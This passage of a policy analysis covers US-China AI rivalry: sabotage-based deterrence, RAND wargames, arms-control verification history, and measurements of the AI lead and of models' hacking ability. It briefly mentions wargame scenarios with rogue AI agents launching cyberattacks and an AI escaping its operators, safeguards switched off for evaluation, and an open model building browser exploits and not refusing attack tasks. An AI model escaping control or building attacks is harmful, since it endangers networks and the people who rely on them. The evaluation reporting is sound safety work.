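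An owner cannot hide a data centre from missiles, but can keep copies of a model elsewhere and divide the work among several sites. A strike might then delay the owner by a few months, and it would confirm the owner's fear of the attacker.

Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an unmistakable nuclear attack, whereas under mutual assured AI malfunction it has to attack first, in peacetime, based on a guess about where a research project is heading. The two sides may disagree about what counts as a bid for dominance. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would risk a war far worse than falling behind, so the data centre's owner may doubt that anyone would do it.

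The threat would be more credible if leaders became convinced that AI would be decisive, but war would also be more likely. RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, finds that a preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage. The danger is greater still if they expect rapid change and think that whoever gets there first will keep the lead.

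RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* presents a formal model in which the United States and China sabotage each other instead of only threatening to. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Adding powerful new weapons, possible pre-emptive strikes or repeated dealings to the model makes the rivalry less stable, although repeated dealings help cooperation in laboratory games.

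In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, propose that the United States prepare to withstand an attack by making the AI industry more resilient. They draw on the steps that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. An attacker that expects to achieve little has less reason to strike in a crisis. Michael Mazarr takes a similar view in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, but adds mutual restraint and assurances to resilience.

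This proposal conflicts with mutual assured AI malfunction, which depends on data centres staying vulnerable. If a lead in AI would let one state disarm the other, a hardened data centre makes the other side more afraid, as a missile defence does. If a lead would bring only a stronger economy and better weapons, a hardened data centre is more like a submarine that can survive an attack, and both sides can safely wait. The case for resilience therefore holds only if the leader cannot use AI to escape nuclear retaliation, which Fearon thinks is probably the case.

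### What players do in AI wargames

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game in which players explore whether and when the United States or China would use cyberattacks, military force or other extreme measures to slow its rival's AI progress. The game is meant to study how beliefs about the pace of AI development affect the risks players take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND presents the early results as initial observations and hypotheses, so they cannot yet be used to estimate how likely an attack would be.

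The same caution applies to most wargames. The designers choose the crisis, the players know that nobody will die, and a game is rarely run often enough to show whether a result was luck. A wargame can show which options experienced people consider and how they justify them, and it may expose information that everyone turns out to need. Girven, of RAND, describes the purpose of its "Day After AGI" exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND ran 52 sessions of them in about a year, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time.

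The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes Cyber Surprise, a scenario used in six sessions in 2025. RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials played the cabinet-level committee that advises the American president in an emergency. They learned that China had an AI system that could find and repair software flaws on its own. American spies were losing access to Chinese networks as the flaws disappeared. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telecommunications, and also Taiwan. The evidence pointed to Beijing but did not prove it was responsible.

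Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system, or to use the remaining access to Chinese networks before it vanished. Some considered stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it" because they feared a lasting shift in the balance of power. Fearon's commitment problem has the same logic, which these experienced players reached without a formal model. They also saw the system's repair of China's own software as a threat, although it was defensive, because it would end an American advantage.

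The players did not know how good the Chinese system was, or how far comparable American models had progressed. They could not tell whether the attacks came from the Chinese government, from an AI that had escaped its operators, or from someone else exploiting the confusion. Because everyone played an American official, no Chinese team could offer an explanation or retaliate. The sessions are therefore better evidence of how an American government might reason under pressure than of how a crisis between the two countries would end.

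Beliefs about AI also divided the players in RAND's Two Moonshots scenario. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players' advice also depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined "AGI". Two officials with the same intelligence could therefore recommend different actions.

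In another scenario, rogue AI agents launched a worldwide cyberattack. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* identifies finding out who was responsible as a key need, because the answer would shape how other countries responded. Players had the same trouble in seven games about a Chinese campaign to stir up American anger over AI. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, they could not tell protest, foreign influence and cyber intrusion apart quickly enough to decide what to do. A way to show that an attack was an accident would have been useful in all these scenarios, and rivals could agree on one without slowing their AI development.

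In Intelligence Rising, a game academics have developed since 2019, players act as rival government leaders and company executives while AI advances. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the project supports the fear that runaway competition will lead to the reckless use of unsafe technology. The findings come from the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. The facilitators' impressions help identify recurring patterns, but the people judging the results had also designed and led many of the games.

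Simulations with a team on each side can also show how easily one side misreads the other. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, recalls a closed-door simulation of a US-China crisis that he helped organise. The American team believed it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team thought the Americans were preparing for combat. Kydd's theory of costly signals assumes that the receiver can recognise the signal, and the Chinese team did not.

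Some analysts now use AI models as players, which makes it easier to repeat a game many times. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a game between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The AI players escalated once they had an explicit objective. This is weak evidence about how governments would behave, but the instructions in games with human players may also produce some of the aggression that analysts attribute to the situation. League and Dawson note that small, uncontrolled runs are normal in wargaming. To find out how much of the escalation in Cyber Surprise came from the scenario, RAND would have to run the game many times and change one thing, such as whether the players could telephone Beijing.

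## What past arms control shows

Governments have negotiated limits on one another's weapons for two centuries, leaving a record of how rivals behaved when their security was at stake. For most of that time, states armed without any agreed limit. Two comparative studies attribute this largely to what a government reveals when it lets a rival check its compliance.

### What inspectors learn

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals rarely agree on the balance of power that an arms race would produce and save the money they would spend on the race. They think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete because a state can prove it is not cheating by letting its rival inspect. States often refuse because the rival would learn too much. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how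 to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

Their model shows how much checking a deal needs. Suppose a deal saves states A and B 10 between them, and B would gain 40 by secretly acquiring a new weapon. Trying costs B 1 a year and has a 10 per cent chance of success, so its expected gain is 0.1 × 40 − 1, or 3. A can offer B up to 10 for keeping the deal, and will withdraw the offer if B gets the weapon or A catches it trying. Ignoring discounting, B keeps the deal if A has at least a 22 per cent chance of catching it each year. If B's chance of success were 20 per cent, A would need a 62.5 per cent chance of catching it.

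If A can reach that level of monitoring with spies and satellites, it needs no inspectors. If it cannot, B has to let inspectors in, and the deal then fails if what the inspectors learn makes A prefer to attack or build up its own forces. Coe and Vaynman find that without this danger, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however great the temptation to cheat.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships but not their armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military planes, and only inspectors could have tracked this. Britain opposed inspections. Its Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material were dangerously low, which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. Britain had promised to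 help protect France from Germany, and officials feared that inspections would show the French how little Britain could do to keep that promise.

In Iraq, the trade-off contributed to a war. Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, and could have tried to prove it. But the inspectors needed to enter his palaces and question the security office that concealed the weapons programmes and guarded his life. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. He obstructed the inspectors, and senior American officials concluded that he had weapons to hide.

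Negotiators have sometimes found ways to check compliance without exposing military secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then decided that it could not accept them at its own plants. The 1987 treaty allowed much narrower access. American engineers developed a sensor for missile factory gates that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

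Coe and Vaynman take the rarity of arms control as given rather than counting how many rivalries produced limits. They test their explanation on Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War, which together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The fear of exposure appears repeatedly in government records from these cases, so it clearly mattered. It is harder to show that this fear mattered most, since a government that doesn't want a limit can also use inspections as an excuse.

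Historians and policy analysts disagree about what the Cold War agreements were for. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used them partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics. Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, credits them with reducing the risk of nuclear war and arguably with keeping the arms race from getting worse. On either view, the superpowers had a reason to want an agreement before they worked out how to verify it.

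### Telling weapons from ordinary technology

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) rates 24 technologies, from machine guns to cyber weapons, on two scales.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether military and civilian versions are developed in the same way, how their owners deploy them, and how quickly one can become the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. A rival has to inspect more closely when military use is hard to distinguish, and close inspection reveals more about the country being inspected when the technology is widely used.

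Some technologies changed category over time, which makes 29 cases:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. Technology put few obstacles in the way of agreement. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Many agreements, with no inspections or restricted ones. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements, often narrow or with close inspection. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons, recent drones and modern biotechnology. Almost no agreements. |

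The most informative cases are those in which rivals first failed to agree and later succeeded. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so Washington wanted inspectors at both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The two governments then signed limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe note that American intelligence had already found the main Soviet space facilities by 1962 but could not separate their civilian and military uses. Better satellites and the clearer separation between missiles and space rockets probably both helped, but one case is not enough to tell which mattered more.

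Civilian spacecraft became harder to distinguish from weapons over time. In the 1960s, American analysts could tell a scientific satellite from a weapon, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections of satellites. Later spacecraft could approach a satellite either to repair it or to wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted to ban the Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the Americans, who regarded it as a civilian vehicle, struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless.

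Vaynman and Volpe rated the cases themselves, and only two fall in the easiest category. They claim only that technology makes agreement easier or harder when other things are equal, and other things seldom were. For example, relations between the superpowers broke down during the years of the anti-satellite talks.

### Measuring nuclear explosions

Rivals who wanted a common AI test would have to agree on how to measure something each would rather keep partly hidden. The United States and the Soviet Union worked on a similar problem for almost forty years, because a limit on nuclear tests was of little use unless each could detect the other's explosions.

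In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries on both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to study how governments could verify a ban on nuclear tests. They agreed on a worldwide network of about 180 monitoring posts, which they thought could detect explosions down to about 5 kilotons (the force of 5,000 tonnes of TNT) if inspectors visited the sites of unclear signals. New American underground tests soon strained the agreement because they produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed, so more earthquakes could be mistaken for explosions. Other scientists also calculated that a bomb in a large underground cavity would send out a much fainter signal.

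By early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

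The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, a number that was also political. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons. President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and his Secretary of State raised the figure after the Defense Secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of the three limits, but the highest interfered least with the American weapons programme.

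The argument then moved to whether Soviet tests were exceeding the limit. Seismologists convert the magnitude of an explosion, M, into its yield in kilotons, q, with a formula of this form:

M = A + B × log q + bias

Seismologists work out the constants A and B in the yield formula from past explosions of known yield. The bias term corrects for the rock under the test site. Hot rock beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan does, so the same bomb produces a stronger signal in Kazakhstan. American scientists had seen the effect in 1965, when they set off an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

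A small error in estimating the bias greatly changes the estimated yield. Suppose B is 0.8 (the United States kept the real value secret) and the Soviet site adds 0.4 to the magnitude. An analyst who ignores the bias will multiply every yield by 10^(0.4/0.8), or about 3.2, and will read a legal 150-kiloton test as 474 kilotons. One who corrects for half the bias will read it as 267 kilotons.

In 1977 the Carter administration began correcting its estimates of Soviet test yields for differences in geology. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* accused the administration of adjusting the figures to avoid confronting Moscow, and argued that within a year Soviet tests again appeared to exceed the 150-kiloton limit by about a factor of two. The Reagan administration later called a number of Soviet tests a "likely" violation. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and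 Marsh, 1987) blamed the accusations on a failure to account properly for geology. Van der Vink and Paine also sided with the seismologists. With the best estimate of the geological bias, a few Soviet tests still came out above the limit, but no more than random error would produce if all of them were legal.

The treaty already required each government to give the other the yields of two explosions for each distinct testing area, which would have helped settle the bias. But this exchange was due only when both had ratified the treaty, and the US Senate twice failed to complete ratification, with some senators saying they could not trust the measurements. Their doubts therefore delayed the data that could have reduced them. The governments exchanged the yields in June 1988, twelve years after the limit took effect.

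Van der Vink and Paine argue that measuring the size of nuclear tests was never the main obstacle to limiting them. Carter wanted a complete test ban and feared that its opponents would use the treaty limiting test size to block it. Reagan and Bush opposed further limits and feared that ratifying the treaty would lead to them. The Soviet Union stopped testing in August 1985 and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined. Reagan declined, and the Soviet Union resumed testing 19 months after it had stopped. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that favoured a ban, but the sequence of events supports their argument.

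### Both sides at the same explosion

Relations improved after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, and in 1987 weapons scientists from both countries joined the diplomats in Geneva to settle how to measure yields. They arranged for both sides to measure two explosions, one at each country's test site. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes this as the first chance for American and Soviet weapons scientists to work together.

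The Nevada explosion took place on 17 August 1988, and the one near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, followed in September. According to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988), Washington wanted Soviet consent to the routine use of CORRTEX, a system that measures a bomb's yield by how fast the shock wave crushes a cable in a nearby hole. Each side could also use its own technique, so they could compare methods on the same bomb.

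The governments later agreed on detailed procedures, and the Senate approved the treaty in September 1990. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought that the personal contact with American physicists mattered more than the procedures. But the experiment did not move Washington closer to a complete ban. In its August 1988 statement, the White House insisted that the United States had to go on testing, and in 1990 the Bush administration told the Senate that it would not consider further restrictions until it had observed the new procedures in use for an unspecified period.

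Another group of scientists had been preparing for a complete ban on nuclear tests since 1976. Sweden, which had no nuclear weapons, had proposed the Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could work together to detect and identify seismic events. *The GSE Story*, a history by Console, a seismologist who attended the last of the earlier expert meetings in 1973, describes a 1969 study that imagined a worldwide network of 50 to 100 high-quality stations. The new group worked out how to run such a network. Its members, mostly seismologists, did not have to decide whether a ban was a good idea.

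Scientists held three worldwide trials of seismic monitoring, the first in 1984 and the second in the early 1990s. The third began full-scale operation in January 1995, while diplomats were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty's seismic network came out of this work, and its designers used it as the model for three other networks, which detect radioactive particles, underwater sound and very low-frequency sound in the air.

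The scientists settled what instruments could detect, how to share data and how to correct for geology. Governments still had to decide how much doubt to accept and whether to give up testing at all. They finished the treaty in 1996, after the Cold War had ended, and it has never entered into force. The United States and China are among the states that have signed but not ratified it.

Part of this experience carries over to AI. Laboratories that test a model under different settings can disagree in good faith, as seismologists did about a Soviet bomb, and measuring the same thing side by side would help in both cases. But nuclear explosions were easier to measure. They shook the ground thousands of kilometres away, so a rival could record them without permission, and a kiloton meant the same in 1990 as in 1974. Testing a model produces no such signal abroad, and a score that indicates danger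 one year may matter much less the next if defenders have caught up.

### Rules that needed little checking

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave both superpowers their first real push towards nuclear arms control, according to the American Foreign Service Association's history *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*. Messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive during the crisis, so in June 1963 the governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline. Neither could gain by secretly breaking this agreement, since a line that one side ignored would be useless to both. Leaders could still lie over it, but it gave away no military secrets and needed no inspectors. The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing have discussed in 2026 would be a similar kind of agreement.

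American and Soviet warships had been shadowing and harassing one another at close range, and some had collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. A captain might have gained something by breaking these rules, but the other ship's crew would see the violation at once and could respond in kind. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints.

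Rules like these reduce accidents but do much less to stop deliberate acts. In February 1988 Soviet warships intentionally bumped two American ones in the Black Sea, in a dispute over the right to sail there. The agreement survived, probably because both navies still wanted its protection against accidents.

### The Biological Weapons Convention and the Baruch Plan

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but did not provide for inspections. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat until 1992, when Boris Yeltsin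 admitted that the military was responsible.

Biotechnology made this kind of cheating easy. Daley notes that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and that the plant around it may be full of legitimate commercial secrets. Later talks on an inspection system failed, partly because of disputes over commercial confidentiality, research on defences against biological weapons, and export controls. Vaynman and Volpe treat the Biological Weapons Convention as the only exception, and a badly flawed one, to the failure of arms control in the category they consider hardest.

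The Baruch Plan had the opposite weakness, since it required more control than either superpower was likely to accept. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy production. The authority would inspect freely, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before the controls were set up. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under the American version, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own bomb project while the United States still had a monopoly. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

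Civilian and military nuclear technology were no easier to tell apart in 1968 than in 1946, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened the way for inspectors to visit civilian nuclear plants in many countries. The treaty required less than the failed 1946 plan. States that already had the bomb kept it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checked that the others were not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. They also saw that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack. The failure in 1946 and the success in 1968 suggest that the terms of a deal can matter as much as the technology it covers.

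### Where frontier AI fits

Vaynman and Volpe, whose chapter in the RAND collection called AI a "dead zone" for arms control, expect it to fall in the hardest category of their 2023 study, alongside cyber weapons and modern biotechnology. Technologies in this category are widely used, and their military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments limit what states do with such technologies instead of what they own, but breaches of these limits come to light only after the damage is done. The study leaves out components and means of production, but its appendix rates semiconductors and high-performance computers as examples and finds that they share both traits.

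Katzke and Futerman, who argued that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, accept this view of AI in general but not of superintelligence. They expect a superintelligence project to need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and they argue that a system nobody has built yet cannot already be part of the economy. They also argue that a state could protect most of its secrets by keeping its military AI out of the data centres where it trains its largest models, and that the benefit of avoiding a race would justify exposing the rest.

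Vaynman and Volpe's four signs of distinguishability give this claim mixed support. A giant data centre is easy to see, but one used to build superintelligence may look the same from above as one that serves millions of chatbot users. A superintelligence project would follow the same path as the next commercial model, with the same chips and many of the same researchers, and its developers might not know in advance which model would turn out to be superintelligent. A company could use the resulting model internally without visibly deploying anything. It could also switch a data centre from serving customers to training a new model far faster than a shipyard could turn a freighter into a battleship.

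The claim about integration is also incomplete, because the data centres, chips and companies that would produce the finished system already serve the economy and sometimes the armed forces, even if the system does not yet exist. Daley lists what a monitor might learn while checking the size of a training run: how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites support national security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process. Separating military work from training would hide some of this, much as the sensor at the missile factory did, but would leave the commercial secrets exposed.

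Better analysis might not solve the problem. Daley points out that AI tools able to spot an undeclared training run in monitoring data could also work out a laboratory's schedule from it. A government that feared this would release less data. Its rival would then be less certain that the government was complying and would ask for more.

Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that their exception depends on scale. If developers learned to spread training across many sites, or to train equally capable models with much less computing power, a superintelligence project would become harder to recognise. Daley adds that a model can gain abilities by reasoning for longer, without a new training run.

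So outsiders could probably tell a very large training run from ordinary AI work, but they would struggle to tell a superintelligence project from an ambitious commercial one. At best, the largest training runs belong beside nuclear technology in the table, because their purpose is hard to determine but they happen in few enough places that governments might accept inspectors there. That would hold only while the most capable models needed the largest data centres and the owners of those data centres kept other sensitive work elsewhere.

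## Measurements of the lead, of attack and defence, and of what rivals can see

Researchers have tried to measure several of the conditions that decide whether rivals race or hold back, including how far the United States leads, whether current models help attackers more than defenders, and how many developers matter. The evidence about what each country can see of the other's work is more scattered. Limited visibility affects all the other figures, because outsiders can test only the models that a developer lets them use.

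### How far ahead the United States is

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that American firms can slow down only by as much as they lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer from any of them.

Most estimates of the lead measure how long ago an American model reached the level of a strong Chinese one. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The strongest American models are closed, so customers can use them only through a service the developer controls. Comparisons of open and closed models therefore serve as rough comparisons of the two countries.

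The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, has published some of the most careful estimates of the lead. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. CAISI found the model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which put it about six months behind. On hacking tasks it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of about four months.

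CAISI estimates an ability score for each model and a difficulty score for each task, choosing the values that best explain which models solved which tasks. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. In its April test of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) rated it at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

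CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own results, which came from different tests, suggested about two. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can tune their models to public tests, and a test on which every model scores at least 90 per cent can't show much of a gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, also found that open models were further behind on private tests (8 to 10 months) than on public ones (4 to 6 months).

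CAISI is part of a government that has a stake in the results, and Chinese laboratories cannot rerun private tests to check them. But CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it could not have picked them because DeepSeek did badly on them.

Even independent testers get different answers for the same model. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, puts GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind, using a composite score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The measured lag also depends on what counts as "level". *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives an average for January to May. For each day, Epoch AI found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. Counting a statistical tie as level in this way shortens the lag.

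*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag from the first day a closed model matched or beat its score. By this measure Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, though the model had not changed. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so estimates differ partly because people made them on different dates.

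The smallest gap comes from Stanford University's AI Index, which put the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The scores come from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The gap was about 40 points, which means that voters would prefer the American model's answer roughly 56 per cent of the time. The percentage gap means little, since adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink it without changing any votes. Voters may also see little difference between two models on everyday questions even when one is much better at long and difficult tasks.

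Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a good example of that problem. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said the model had "all but erased" the American lead, citing its place in Arena's tests of website coding. Five days later, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI published a joint test of its hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covering 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models achieved the most serious kind of break-in on an average of 20 of them, and Kimi K3 on none.

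Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, published by the Asia Society, writes that the lead has narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three. He gives no source or method for either figure, so it is hard to weigh them against the others:

| Estimate | Model | Yardstick | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine tests, two of them not public | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own figures, April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
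| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Nine tests, one of them private | About 6 months |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May | Best open model each day | Epoch's own composite index | 4 months |
| Raschka, 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 months |
| Graylin | Not stated | Not stated | 2 to 3 months |

The gap may now be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggests it could reach nine months, because Chinese firms are losing access to rented American chips and American firms are making their models harder to copy. The evidence for this forecast so far is a few weeks of scores, plus reports that Z.ai has delayed its releases.

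All these estimates compare models that outsiders can use. If the measured lead is three months, but American laboratories use each new model internally for four months before release and Chinese laboratories for one, the real lead is six months. If the American laboratories waited one month and the Chinese four, there would be no lead. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with private models, and nobody outside them knows how much earlier. The hidden part of the lead may matter most, because an unreleased model can also speed up work on its successor.

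The best public Chinese models are probably three to eight months behind, and the longer estimates deserve more weight for difficult work. The record gives weak support to defensive realism. Followers have repeatedly reached the leader's level within a year, so a state that fell behind after showing restraint might recover, and being first has not so far guaranteed a lasting lead. But the followers learned partly from models that the leaders had released, and the record covers no period in which AI greatly accelerated AI research. A lead of a few months also leaves the United States little room to slow down alone.

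### Whether AI favours attackers

In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI then built harder simulations, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that Zero Energy took five months to build, and that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to beat it.

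Two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy by 1 December, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median successful run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

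For the test, AISI switched off the safeguards that block hacking requests in the public versions of the models. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the researchers intended, though no passwords, so the results apply to an intruder who is already inside the network. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026), Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautions that the results do not show whether a model could evade a capable security team. Haigh also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and AISI believes the models can probably do more than they did in the test.

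Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws before attackers do, but a published fix can help attackers until users install it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October study in which GLM 5.3, another of Z.ai's open models, started from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at costs of around $1,000.

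Defenders' best advantage at present is time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimates that open models match the hacking ability of closed ones after 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use that period to find and repair weaknesses. Afterwards anyone can run a similar model, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Attackers would also meet few refusals. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building attacks.

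Much of the necessary defence is routine. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* (2026) summarises the NCSC's annual report, which found that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or misuse of a valid account. Haigh advised repairing flaws within hours, watching networks continuously and disconnecting old systems, and acknowledged that none of this was new. A country that followed this advice would leave attackers far fewer weaknesses to exploit.

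Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that an AI-enabled attack had hit the government department that pays pensions and benefits, and some of its services were still offline a week later, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. The US National Security Agency warned in the same week that discoveries by AI companies, together with advances in quantum computing, threatened the encryption that protects banks and governments. Washington and Beijing both rely on encryption, so a general failure would hurt each of them.

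Biology has no comparable public measurement. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but it did not check whether the answers were right.

The cyber results support the theories that expect fear and competition. They suggest that AI now helps attackers more than defenders on poorly maintained civilian networks, and the same model can be used for both attack and defence. That combination is the most dangerous of Jervis's four worlds. The evidence is fairly strong for these civilian networks but much weaker for military networks with active defenders, and none of these tests measures whether AI could help destroy a rival's nuclear forces. The results also point to a danger both governments share, because criminals can download the same models.

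### What each country can see of the other's work

The US government can examine a Chinese open-weight model closely. CAISI downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from a public website, ran it on its own servers, and reproduced two of the company's published results to check its setup. Graylin says that Chinese laboratories usually publish detailed technical papers with their major releases. Because Z.ai is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, CAISI could also report its 2025 revenue of $105 million.

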